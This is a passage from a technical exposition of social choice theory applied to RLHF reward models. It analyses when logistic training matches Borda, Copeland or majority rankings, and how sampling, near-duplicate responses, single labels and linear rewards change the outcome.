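**Pareto optimality holds if every annotator has a transitive ranking.** Suppose everyone prefers a to b. For any third alternative c, an annotator who prefers b to c must also prefer a to c, so P(a≻c) ≥ P(b≻c). The direct comparison adds a lead of one, since P(a≻b) = 1 and P(b≻a) = 0. Therefore

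B(a) − B(b) ≥ 1/(m − 1) > 0.

The result also holds if annotators choose at random according to personal Bradley-Terry models and every annotator scores a above b. Each annotator is then more likely to choose a over c than b over c, for any third alternative c, and P(a≻b) is above one half.

The guarantee fails if individual annotators have cyclic preferences. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a single labeller who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Every label comparing a and b favours a, but training gives all three alternatives the same reward. Adding a fourth alternative can reverse the order of a and b. Suppose every annotator prefers a to b, b to both c and d, both c and d to a, and c to d. Then b has two wins and a has one, so training ranks b above a although every annotator prefers a to b.

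**The Borda ranking never puts a Condorcet winner last or a Condorcet loser first.** A Condorcet loser is an alternative that loses every pairwise majority vote. In each pair, the two preference rates add up to one, so the average Borda score over all alternatives is one half. A Condorcet winner has a preference rate above one half against every rival, so its Borda score is above average and some other alternative must score lower. Likewise, a Condorcet loser scores below one half, so some other alternative must score higher. *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules* (2025) uses the same averaging argument for the Condorcet loser. Since the argument uses only preference rates, it holds even if individual annotators have cyclic preferences.

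According to *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026), the Borda count is the only scoring rule that never selects a Condorcet loser. The paper credits this result to Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein in 1976 and to Okamoto and Sakai in 2019. Scoring rules award a fixed number of points for each position in a ranking. For three alternatives, the Borda count awards 2, 1 and 0 points, while plurality voting awards 1, 0 and 0.

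### When Borda and majority order agree

The Borda ranking coincides with the majority ranking if the preference rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that whenever P(a≻b) and P(b≻c) are both at least one half,

P(a≻c) ≥ max{P(a≻b), P(b≻c)}.

In words, suppose a is at least as popular as b, and b is at least as popular as c. Then a must do at least as well against c as it does against b, and at least as well against c as b does.

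**Theorem.** Under strong stochastic transitivity, B(a) > B(b) exactly when P(a≻b) > ½.

*Proof.* Suppose P(a≻b) ≥ ½, and let c be any third alternative. There are three cases.

- If P(b≻c) ≥ ½, the condition gives P(a≻c) ≥ P(b≻c) directly.
- If P(b≻c) < ½ ≤ P(a≻c), then again P(a≻c) ≥ P(b≻c).
- If both rates are below ½, then P(c≻a) > ½. Applying the condition to c, a and b gives P(c≻b) ≥ P(c≻a), which is the same as P(a≻c) ≥ P(b≻c).

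So a does at least as well as b against every third alternative. If P(a≻b) > ½, a also wins the direct comparison, and therefore B(a) > B(b). If P(a≻b) = ½, the argument works in both directions, so a and b have equal rates against every third alternative and equal Borda scores. If P(a≻b) < ½, swapping a and b shows that b has the higher score. ∎

Under this condition, the ranking therefore meets the Condorcet winner criterion, majority consistency and pairwise majority consistency. Data that follow a Bradley-Terry model satisfy the condition. If r(a) ≥ r(b) ≥ r(c), the gap between a and c is at least as large as the other two gaps, and σ turns larger gaps into higher preference rates.

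The same reasoning covers some forms of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider annotators whose utility for each alternative is its average utility plus an independent, identically distributed random deviation. They prove that, under a mild condition on the distribution, training ranks the alternatives by average utility. The preference rate for a pair then depends only on the difference between the two averages and never falls as that difference grows, which gives strong stochastic transitivity. Assuming the same distribution for every alternative rules out a response that divides annotators much more than the others do.

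In the running example, a divides annotators in this way, because 60% rank it first and 40% rank it last. Since P(a≻b) = 0.6 and P(b≻c) = 0.9, strong stochastic transitivity would require P(a≻c) to be at least 0.9, but it is only 0.6. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the Borda order to match the majority order. The population used earlier to compare loss functions violates it, with rates of 0.6 for a over b, 0.98 for b over c and 0.8 for a over c, yet the two orders still match.

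### The dispute between Borda and Condorcet

Supporters of the Borda count can defend b's victory in the running example as a sensible compromise. All annotators rank b first or second, while 40% rank a last. For a language model with a broad public, a response that everyone finds tolerable may be better than one that a narrow majority loves and a large minority dislikes most. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile within each annotator's own distribution of utilities. Because percentiles have a fixed range, annotators with extreme feelings can't dominate the result. The researchers note that this neglects a minority with much at stake, but also that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

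In 1974, Peyton Young gave a more formal defence by proving that the Borda count is the only rule for choosing winners that meets four requirements. The rule must treat all alternatives alike, pick a lone voter's favourite, and declare a complete tie if every pairwise vote is tied. It must also be consistent, meaning that if some alternatives win in both of two separate groups of voters, exactly those alternatives win when the groups merge.

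A small example shows how consistency conflicts with the Condorcet winner criterion.

| Group | Rankings | a against b | a against c | b against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 3 voters | 2 × (b, a, c), 1 × (a, b, c) | 1–2 | 3–0 | 3–0 |
| Second, 6 voters | 2 × (a, b, c), 2 × (b, c, a), 2 × (c, a, b) | 4–2 | 2–4 | 4–2 |
| Merged, 9 voters | All of the above | 5–4 | 5–4 | 7–2 |

In the first group, b is the Condorcet winner. The second group is a symmetric cycle, so any rule that treats voters and alternatives alike must declare a three-way tie. Consistency then requires b to win the merged election, but a is the Condorcet winner of that election. The Borda count elects b, with 11 pairwise wins to 10 for a and 6 for c.

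The mathematician Donald Saari has argued that voters like those in the second group should cancel out, because their rankings favour each alternative equally. His argument also applies to the running example, where the majority margins around the loop from a to b to c and back to a are 0.2, 0.8 and −0.2, which average about 0.27. Subtracting this average from each margin removes the cyclic part of the preferences without changing any Borda score. It also turns a's 60–40 lead over b into a deficit of about 47–53. On Saari's view, a's majority comes entirely from a cycle that gives no evidence about which alternative is best.

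The economist Eric Maskin defends the Borda count by weakening independence of irrelevant alternatives. His version lets the order of a and b depend on which of the two each voter prefers and on how many alternatives the voter places between them, which is a rough sign of how strong the preference is. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes that the Borda count satisfies this weaker axiom together with Pareto optimality, for all possible rankings and without a dictator, and so escapes Arrow's theorem. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) shows that, with more than three alternatives, any rule that accepts all possible rankings, treats voters alike and alternatives alike, and satisfies the weaker axiom produces a ranking that depends only on Borda scores.

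Supporters of Condorcet's principle reply that 60% of annotators would replace b with a if given the choice. In the nine-voter example, four of the six voters in the second group prefer a to b. The group's votes form a cycle only when c is included, and it's not obvious why c should cancel the group's majority preference for a over b.

The number of alternatives ranked between two responses can also be a poor measure of how strongly an annotator prefers one to the other. Under Siththaranjan and colleagues' utilities, the 60% group values a 7 points more than b but ranks nothing between them. The 30% group values b only 3 points more than a but ranks c between them. The Borda count therefore gives the weaker preference twice the weight per annotator. This number also depends on which responses the developer happened to sample.

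Simulations comparing the Borda count with minimax give mixed results. *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) favours minimax, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the alternative whose worst defeat is smallest. It criticises the Borda count for missing Condorcet winners and being unusually open to strategic voting. In simulations where voters preferred the candidates closest to their own positions, minimax did better than the Borda count. When some candidates were also more attractive to voters in general, the Borda count was the only rule tested that chose the candidate with the highest average rating more often than minimax.

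According to the paper, this result has little practical importance, partly because models based purely on positions fit real election data much better. Responses from a language model may be closer to the second simulation, since most annotators value accuracy and clarity, but the first may be more relevant to questions of politics or tone.

### How often the problem arises in random electorates

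Wilson and Pritchard also report that, with three candidates, a large electorate and impartial anonymous culture, the Borda count elects the Condorcet winner in 41/45 (91.1%) of the cases where one exists, compared with 88.1% for plurality voting. Since one case in 16 has no Condorcet winner, the Borda count fails to elect an existing Condorcet winner in one case in 12 overall. In the running example, a also has the most first places, but this makes such a failure only slightly less likely. When the Condorcet winner also wins under plurality voting, the Borda count still fails to elect it 7.7% of the time.

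Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker, in *Which Scoring Rule Maximizes Condorcet Efficiency?*, show that the Borda count does not quite have the highest Condorcet efficiency of any scoring rule under impartial anonymous culture, contrary to an earlier published result. It does under impartial culture, another standard assumption, where each voter independently draws a ranking and all rankings are equally likely. Even then, it fails to select almost 10% of Condorcet winners with three candidates, and computer calculations suggest that this share rises with the number of candidates.

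Liu and colleagues study how often cycles arise among language-model responses. For three responses, their simulation finds majority cycles in about 6% of cases, in line with the exact figure of one in 16. For n responses and at least three labellers, they prove that the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This holds under impartial culture. It also holds if labellers draw rankings from a Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight and fills the positions from the top down, choosing among the remaining responses in proportion to their weights. The weights must stay within fixed limits as n grows, and the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of labellers.

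A Condorcet winner can exist even when some responses form a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, while a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses, n, grows. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, derives the rate of this decline under impartial culture with a fixed odd number of voters. With three voters, the probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. With many voters, it approaches 1/n. Sauermann also shows that other distributions of rankings can make a Condorcet winner much less likely than impartial culture does. Liu and colleagues extend the same rates to the Luce model, up to logarithmic factors.

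If large sets of responses produced such preferences, the Condorcet winner criterion would seldom apply, because there would seldom be a Condorcet winner. But impartial culture assumes that no response is better than any other, and the limits on the Luce weights prevent any response from being far better than the rest, however many there are. Real sets often include responses that nearly everyone rejects, so these models probably exaggerate how often cycles occur. The theorems also describe what happens as n grows, and they give little indication of how likely a Condorcet winner is among the four to nine responses that OpenAI's labellers ranked.

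### What preference rates can and cannot support

A developer's alternatives to the Borda count depend on what information the data contain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count is the only scoring rule that one can compute from preference rates alone, up to affine changes. These changes multiply all the points by the same positive number or add the same number to each, which doesn't affect the ranking.

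The proof compares two populations of two annotators.

| Population | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, c | c, a, b |
| 2 | a, b, c | c, b, a |

In both populations, every pair splits 50–50, so a method that uses only preference rates must give the same result for both. If a scoring rule awards t points for first place, u for second and v for third, then a gets 2u points and b gets t + v in population 1, while a gets t + v and b gets 2u in population 2. The two results can agree only if a and b tie, which requires 2u = t + v. Moving from third to second place must therefore earn as many points as moving from second to first. With more alternatives, the same argument applies to any three neighbouring positions, so all the steps must be equal, as they are in the Borda count.

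Preference rates alone are not enough for plurality voting, because they don't determine how many annotators rank each response first. The rates in the running example could also come from a population in which 50% of annotators rank the responses a > b > c, 30% rank them b > c > a, 10% rank them b > a > c, and 10% rank them c > a > b. In that population, a is no longer the first choice of a majority of annotators.

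The Borda ranking also can't reliably order alternatives by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which alternative a has utility 0 for everyone. In one population, b has utility 3 for half the annotators and −1 for the other half, so its average is 1. In another, b has utility 1 for half and −3 for the other half, so its average is −1. Annotators split evenly between a and b in both populations, so no method that uses only the comparisons can rank the two alternatives by average utility in both cases, however much data it has.

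Majority rules remain possible because preference rates show which alternative wins each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Copeland rule needs only this information. It would rank alternative a first in the running example and in every other population with the same rates. A developer could therefore replace the Borda count with the Copeland rule without asking annotators for full rankings, provided each pair has enough labels to identify the majority.

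## Theorems on how the comparisons are collected

The same annotators, with the same preferences, can produce different rankings depending on which responses they compare. In the counterexamples above, every pair is equally common. This is seldom true of real data sets, because language models generate some responses more often than others and developers can afford to label only some of the pairs.

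### The choice of rivals

The Borda theorem measures each response against rivals drawn from a sampling distribution D. If self-comparisons count as ties, the gap between two scores is

B(a) − B(b) = (P(a≻b) − ½)(D(a) + D(b)) + Σ_c D(c) [P(a≻c) − P(b≻c)],

where c runs over all the other alternatives. In the running example, a beats both b and c by 60 to 40, and b beats c by 90 to 10. The formula then gives

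B(a) − B(b) = 0.1(1 − D(c)) − 0.3 D(c) = 0.1 − 0.4 D(c).

So a ranks above b exactly when c makes up less than a quarter of the samples, regardless of how the rest are split between a and b. Equal sampling gives c a third of the samples, which is why b came first.

Developers often don't choose D deliberately. In the usual procedure, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, the language model generates both responses in each pair, so D is the model's output distribution. Training ranks a first if the model produces c 20% of the time, but ranks b first if it produces c 30% of the time. Switching to a later version of the model before collecting data could therefore reverse the ranking without any change in the annotators' opinions.

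If a Condorcet winner exists, some sampling distribution ranks it first. When nearly all the samples are the Condorcet winner, it is mostly compared with itself, which counts as a tie, so it scores close to one half. Each rival is mostly compared with the winner and scores below one half. This is not a practical remedy because the developer would have to know the winner beforehand.

Shirali and colleagues show how little the sampling has to change. In their example, two equally large groups of annotators choose according to Bradley-Terry models with the following rewards.

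| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The population prefers y to x by 50.2% to 49.8%. Against z, x wins 57.5% of the time and y wins 52.0%. If x and y are equally common, DPO ranks y above x when z makes up 2% of the samples, and x above y when z makes up 4%. By the formula above, the order changes at about 3.7%.

This dependence remains with unlimited data, unless a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce every preference rate. D determines how much weight an error on each pair gets, and more data from the same D only brings the fit closer to the compromise those weights produce. Shirali and colleagues contrast this with the policy that maximises the average reward across annotators, which does not depend on how the data were collected.

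Shirali and colleagues find the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey, which asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treat the four possible answers as alternatives and estimate rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. With equal sampling, the third answer has the highest Borda score, although it is each group's second or third preference. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability puts a different answer first. The respondents did not compare pairs of answers, so the preference rates come from a model of their responses. The example still shows that the effect can arise with realistic divisions of opinion.

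### Unequal numbers of comparisons

Even an uneven D imposes a pattern on the data, because it makes the frequency of each pair proportional to D(a)D(b). Suppose instead that each pair can have any number of labels, and let w(a,b) be its share of all comparisons. The loss is

L(r) = −Σ_{a≠b} w(a,b) P(a≻b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)).

Setting its derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives

Σ_b w(a,b) σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b w(a,b) P(a≻b).

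Each alternative's predicted wins still equal its actual wins, but the last step of the Borda proof fails. That step used one increasing function f to convert every reward into a Borda score. Now each alternative a has its own function, f_a(t) = Σ_b w(a,b) σ(t − r(b)). An alternative may therefore have more wins because it was compared more often or faced weaker opponents, rather than because its reward is higher.

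A Bradley-Terry fit takes the strength of opponents into account, which can be an advantage when some alternatives face stronger opponents than others. Suppose the preference rates follow a Bradley-Terry model in which a beats b 60% of the time, b beats c 90% of the time and a beats c 93% of the time. If a mostly faces b, and b mostly faces c, then a wins about 60% of its comparisons and b wins about 90%, but the fit still ranks a first. Chess ratings similarly adjust for the strength of opponents when a player enters only strong tournaments.

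With three alternatives, unequal counts still produce a Borda ranking for some sampling distribution D, as long as every pair has some labels. Setting D(a) proportional to √(w(a,b) w(a,c) / w(b,c)), and likewise for b and c, reproduces the three pair frequencies. Four alternatives form six pairs, and four sampling probabilities generally can't match six frequencies.

The ranking can then contradict every possible Borda score. Consider this population, in which everyone ranks a immediately above b.

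| Share of annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | a, b, d, c |
| 40% | c, a, b, d |
| 20% | d, a, b, c |

Suppose a and b each beat c 60% of the time and d 80% of the time, and a always beats b. Then a has the higher Borda score under any D. But suppose the developer collects 1,000 labels on each of the pairs a–c, c–d and d–b, and only 10 on each of the other three. If the labels match the population rates, training puts b about 1.2 above a.

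In the three large sets of labels, a is slightly ahead of c, c is slightly behind d, and b is far ahead of d. Together, these comparisons put b well above a, and the ten labels that favour a are too few to outweigh thousands. Every annotator prefers a to b, so ranking b higher violates Pareto optimality, even though all the annotators have transitive preferences and the reward is unrestricted.

In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) study fits of this kind with arbitrary counts. One of their motivations is a project that pooled many people's choices between kidney patients, fitted a single Bradley-Terry model, and used the scores to help prioritize patients. They test these fits against four axioms, adapted to counts of pairwise wins.

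| Axiom | Requirement | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | If a beats b more often than it loses to b, and has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other alternative, a is not ranked below b. | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Extra labels for a over b never lower a's reward, or raise b's, relative to any other alternative. | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majorities on all pairs form a ranking, the output agrees with it. | No |
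| Separability | If two data sets both rank a above b, so does the combined data set. | No |

Their version of Pareto efficiency compares numbers of wins and losses, so it doesn't apply to the four-alternative population above, where b has 800 recorded wins over d and a has only 8. The axiom holds because if a satisfied the condition but had a lower reward than b, swapping the two rewards would make the data more probable, so the original rewards could not have been the best fit.

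In the counterexample to pairwise majority consistency, alternative a beats both b and c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is a, b, c, but the Bradley-Terry fit puts b first, with rewards of 0 for a, 0.316 for b and −1.256 for c. If b had beaten c by only 4 to 1, a and b would have equal rewards, and each further win over c would put b further ahead.

This counterexample does not rely on the unequal number of comparisons, although Xiao and colleagues say it does. With the same win rates and equal counts, the Borda scores are 0.60 for a and 0.65 for b, so b still comes first. The data are very close to those in the running example.

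Noothigattu and colleagues also measure how often the Bradley-Terry fit departs from the majority ranking with three alternatives. They draw the three pairwise majorities uniformly between 50% and 100%, all consistent with the ranking a, b, c, and the fit returns a different ranking in 16.6% of cases. The Borda formula gives exactly one in six when every pair is compared equally often, and in half of these cases the Condorcet winner loses first place. The uniform distribution is a mathematical convenience, so the figure is weak evidence of how often real annotators produce such data.

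Under monotonicity, a label can only move the two compared alternatives in the intended direction, so an honest label cannot hurt an annotator's favourite response when that response is one of the two. Noothigattu and colleagues interpret this as an incentive to take part. The incentive is limited because a label can also affect alternatives outside the comparison. In the earlier example of misreporting, honest labels for *b* over *c* caused *a* to lose first place.

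Separability fails because pairs have unequal numbers of labels. In the paper's example, both data sets favour a over c by 6 to 4. The first also has c beating b by 100 to 1, and the second has b beating a by 100 to 1. Each data set alone ranks a above c, but when they are combined, the strong preferences for c over b and b over a outweigh a's 12 to 8 lead over c. If every pair within each data set had the same number of labels, the Borda totals would add up, and a Bradley-Terry fit could not violate separability.

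### Paraphrases and other near-duplicates

Generating several versions of the same answer also changes the effective sampling distribution. Suppose the developer adds two paraphrases of b to the running example, and annotators are indifferent among the three versions. With uniform sampling over the five responses, a scores 0.58 and each version of b scores 0.56, so a now leads. This happens because the paraphrases reduce c's share of the samples from a third to a fifth, below the threshold of a quarter. With only one paraphrase, c's share would be exactly a quarter, and a and b would tie.

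The extra versions hurt b because many of its comparisons are now against other versions of itself, which it ties, instead of against c, which it beats. Adding a paraphrase of c raises c's share to a third and puts b back in first place.

Such duplicates are common in generated text. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model's outputs tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, which appear with different wording, order or length. The number of versions in the data depends partly on how the developer samples and filters responses. Developers can easily remove exact copies, but near-duplicates are harder to identify.

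In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones, the requirement that duplicating a candidate should not change an election's result. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts this requirement to rewards. It represents each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together, and assumes that each annotator's rewards change only gradually with distance. Robustness to approximate clones then requires the following.

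For every set of alternatives and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that, if the developer adds a response x′ within ε of an existing response x,

- the new rewards of x and x′ differ by at most δ, and
- the reward of every existing alternative changes by at most δ.

The observed preference rates must equal the population rates both before and after the addition. Otherwise, rewards could change simply because the larger data set gave better estimates.

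Logistic training with a quadratic penalty fails this test. In the running example, the paraphrases change the winner even if they are exact copies of b, so moving them closer to b can't remove the effect.

Procaccia and colleagues correct the problem by giving each response x a weight v(x), the fraction of the response space that lies closer to x than to any other sampled response. They multiply each pair's loss by v(x)v(y) and each response's penalty by v(x). The weights add up to one, so the new loss has the same form as the loss in the Borda theorem, with v in place of D. Training therefore ranks responses by the weighted average win rate Σ_y v(y) P(x≻y).

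Their illustration uses a square with responses at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate beside the third corner changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response's weight falls to 0.025, and its duplicate gets 0.395. This uneven split hardly matters, because the two responses have almost the same preference rates. The important quantity is their combined weight of 0.42, which is close to the original 0.375 and gets closer as the duplicate moves towards the corner.

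The method makes the ranking insensitive to the number of paraphrases, but the developer still has to decide how much each kind of answer should count. In the running example, b leads if c's region covers more than a quarter of the response space, and a leads if it covers less. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that the guarantee depends on the chosen representation, the measure of distance and the boundaries of the space. Procaccia and colleagues interpret the weighted loss as an approximation to training on every response in the space, with the nearest sampled response standing in for each missing one. This is attractive if the space contains plausible answers, but harder to justify if large regions correspond to text that no model would write.

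In their case study, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini writes descriptions of Paris and also plays three types of annotator, who care to different degrees about food, art and romance. Neural networks then learn rewards from two sets of comparisons, one of which contains added near-duplicates. Under standard training, adding the near-duplicates shifts the highest average reward from descriptions about romance to descriptions about art. Under the weighted loss, the averages barely change.

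The experiment uses one prompt, simulated annotators and deliberately added clones. Procaccia and colleagues say that it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. The theorem assumes many labels on every pair, but each response in the experiment appears in only one comparison, so the result does suggest that the correction can help even when that assumption fails.

### One label per pair

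Most developers can't afford many labels on every pair of responses. Xiao and colleagues argue that this scarcity helps explain why RLHF works well in practice despite violating many voting axioms. They assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt, possibly a different annotator for each pair. Under this assumption, training satisfies the Condorcet winner criterion and pairwise majority consistency.

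The proof uses the Borda theorem. With one label per pair, every observed preference rate is either 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is the share of its rivals that it beats. Among m responses, one that beats all the others has m − 1 wins, and each of the others has at most m − 2 because it lost to the winner. If the labels form a complete ranking, the numbers of wins run from m − 1 down to 0 in the order of the ranking. The theorem needs a penalty on the rewards in this case, because without one a response that never loses has no finite best-fitting reward.

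Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that training on single labels does not satisfy Pareto optimality or majority consistency. Pareto optimality can fail even when no annotator has cyclic preferences. In the four-alternative population above, everyone ranks a immediately above b. The single labels on a–c and a–d may come from people who rank a below c and d, while the labels on b–c and b–d come from people who rank b above both. Then b wins two comparisons and a wins only one. This happens 3.8% of the time if the developer chooses an annotator independently for each pair.

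The larger difficulty is that the "majority" in this theorem is a single label. The guarantee therefore concerns the recorded labels, which may differ greatly from the population's preferences. In the running example, where a is the population's Condorcet winner, independent single labels produce the following results.

| Recorded result | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a beats both rivals | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.36 |
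| b beats both rivals | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| c beats both rivals | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 |
| The labels form a cycle | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.24 |

Training is equally likely to rank a or b first, and all three responses tie in almost a quarter of cases. On average, a has 1.2 recorded wins and b has 1.3, which again matches the Borda order.

If one annotator labels all three pairs for a prompt according to a fixed ranking, the labels contain no cycles and training reproduces that annotator's ranking. The outcome for each prompt therefore depends entirely on which annotator received it, and a comes first with probability 0.6, b with probability 0.3 and c with probability 0.1.

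The theorem also treats each prompt separately, whereas a reward model learns from many prompts at once. Thousands of prompts might raise the same issue, each with responses like a, b and c and one label per pair. If the model gives equivalent responses the same reward on every prompt, their labels combine into a single loss. About 60% of the labels comparing a with b will favour a, and the shares for the other pairs will also approach the population's preference rates. Training then ranks b first, as it would with many labels on one prompt. Real prompts and responses vary more than this, but a reward model cannot generalise without some pooling. The single-label theorem is therefore a weak explanation for the success of RLHF. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority axioms largely incidental, because it results from the cost of labelling.

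### Training on majority votes

When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing their labels with a single majority decision before training. The loss becomes

L(r) = −Σ_{a≠b} 1[P(a≻b) > ½] log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where the indicator 1[·] equals one if the majority prefers a to b and zero otherwise. Xiao and colleagues credit an earlier discussion of this loss to Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, who studied linear rewards.

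The Borda theorem now applies to majority decisions instead of preference rates. Each decision counts as 0 or 1, so a response's score is the share of its pairwise contests that it wins. Training therefore implements the Copeland rule. The result requires every pair to have the same total weight. A tied pair would drop out of the loss as written, so the developer should break ties or record half a win for each side.

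If annotators have complete, transitive rankings and there are no ties, the new loss satisfies Pareto optimality, majority consistency, the Condorcet winner criterion and pairwise majority consistency. The last two follow by the same argument as with single labels, except that the majorities are now majorities of annotators. Majority consistency follows from the Condorcet winner criterion. Pareto optimality holds because if everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and, because the rankings are transitive, also beats everything that b beats.

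Majority voting also removes some of the dependence on sampling. Under an uneven sampling distribution D, a Condorcet winner a scores 1 − D(a)/2, where a comparison with itself counts as half a win. A rival b loses to a, so it scores at most 1 − D(a) − D(b)/2. The Condorcet winner therefore ranks first under any D, and adding paraphrases of b can't change that. If the majorities form a cycle, D can still determine which response ranks first.

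The method also violates robustness to approximate clones, which are near-duplicate responses. If 50.1% of annotators prefer one paraphrase to another, the majority vote turns this negligible difference into a full win, and the two paraphrases receive clearly different rewards however similar they are.

Ordinary pairs lose information in the same way. In the running example, a beats b with 60% of the vote and b beats c with 90%, but the majority decisions record both only as wins. With equal sampling and a penalty of λ = 0.1, training on these decisions gives rewards of 1.13 for a, 0 for b and −1.13 for c, so the gap between a and b is the same as the gap between b and c.

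Small panels can also get close majorities wrong. With three independent labels per pair in the running example, a wins both of its contests with probability 0.42, up from 0.36 with single labels. Raising that probability to 0.95 takes roughly 90 labels per pair. Xiao and colleagues list the need for many more annotators and labels as the main limitation of their proposal. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already replace conflicting labels with the majority label before fitting the reward, treating the minority's choices as noise. This moves those systems towards the Copeland rule, but with only a few labels per pair they follow the majority of a small panel, which may differ from the majority of the population.

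When a Condorcet winner exists, majority-vote training also needs a penalty, because the majority labels record no defeats for the winner. The standard loss usually avoids this problem because it counts the minority's labels as defeats.

Xiao and colleagues' proof sets the derivative of the loss to zero, which assumes that a finite best fit exists. Adding the quadratic penalty guarantees that one exists and preserves the Copeland ranking when all pairs have equal weight. But the sizes of the rewards then depend heavily on the penalty's strength, λ. In the running example, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 increases each reward gap from 1.13 to about 2.57 but leaves the majority decisions unchanged. In RLHF, larger gaps move the policy further towards a, so the developer's choice of λ partly determines how strongly the trained model favours the majority's choice.

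## Theorems on limited reward models

The Borda theorem assumes that training can set each response's reward independently. A real reward model computes rewards from features of the text, using the same parameters for every prompt. If annotators have transitive preferences and all prefer one response to another, the Borda count always ranks the preferred response higher. Logistic training with such a limited reward model can reverse this order.

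### Linear social choice

Many reward models consist of a language model that turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, followed by a final layer that combines the numbers into one score. Ge and colleagues study the simplest version. Each response a has a fixed feature vector x_a with d entries, and its reward is linear:

r(a) = ⟨θ, x_a⟩ = θ₁x_{a,1} + … + θ_d x_{a,d}.

Training can choose only the d entries of θ. Ge and colleagues call the problem of aggregating preferences under this restriction linear social choice.

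A linear reward cannot produce every ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with a single feature, equal to 0, 1 and 2. A positive θ ranks them from the highest feature to the lowest, and a negative θ does the reverse, so the other four of the six possible rankings are impossible. More features make more rankings possible, but a response whose features are a weighted average of other responses' features can never have a higher reward than all of those responses.

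In the model, each annotator also has a linear reward and reports the complete ranking it produces. A ranking is feasible if some linear reward produces it without ties, and the output must be feasible. Pareto optimality is defined as before. Pairwise majority consistency applies only when the majority ranking is feasible.

Part of the Borda result survives. If r is linear, setting the derivative of the logistic loss to zero gives

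Σ_a D(a) x_a [f(r(a)) − B(a)] = 0,

where f(r(a)) is the predicted win rate of a, B(a) is its Borda score and D is the sampling distribution. An unrestricted reward makes every bracket zero. A linear reward has to satisfy only d equations, so its errors on individual responses need only cancel within d weighted sums. The annotators' preferences still affect θ only through the Borda scores, but the resulting ranking need not follow them.

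### How training overrules a unanimous preference

Let ℓ(t) be the loss on a comparison that the winner leads by t. Ge and colleagues prove that minimising the total loss over linear rewards violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency if

- ℓ is convex,
- some value of t has a lower loss than a tie, and
- ℓ either never increases with t or is strictly convex.

The logistic, exponential and hinge losses meet these conditions. The theorem holds even if every annotator supplies a complete ranking and every pair counts equally.

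The proof starts with three responses in two dimensions, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A share p > 1/2 of the annotators ranks them a, b, c, and the rest rank them c, b, a. Since c is at the origin, its reward is always 0, while θ can give a and b any rewards. The rewards that minimize the logistic loss are evenly spaced, so θ = (s, 0) for some positive s. If p = 0.6, s is about 0.27.

We now add a copy of each response at the same point. Every comparison between different points then appears four times, and comparing a response with its own copy adds only a constant, so the best θ stays the same. If we then move the copies slightly, the best θ also moves only slightly. We move c′, the copy of c, a little to the left and even less upwards, so a θ close to (s, 0) gives it a lower reward than c. But both groups can prefer c′, the first group because it cares a great deal about the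 second feature, and the second group because it dislikes the first feature.

The following instance has p = 0.6. Each group's column gives rewards that produce that group's ranking, and the last column gives the logistic fit, with θ ≈ (0.221, 0.091).

| Response | Features | First group, θ = (1, 3) | Second group, θ = (−1, 0) | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.60 | 0.533 |
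| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.56 | 0.511 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.52 | 0.312 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.48 | 0.290 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.52 | −0.018 |

Every annotator prefers c′ to c, yet training ranks c′ last. An unrestricted reward would have tied c′ with b. The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the first group's ranking is feasible and agrees with the majority on every pair. The majority is 60% on each pair except c′ and c, where annotators are unanimous.

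Nasipuri and colleagues report that the published proof uses an incorrect value of θ and that correcting this value establishes the theorem. Ge and colleagues assign the first group the vector (1, 1), which does not produce the ranking they state. In the instance above, it would give c′ a reward of −0.05 and rank c′ below c. Any vector (1, K) with K > 2 produces the intended ranking here, and a large enough K does so in the general construction.

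### Disagreement as a budget

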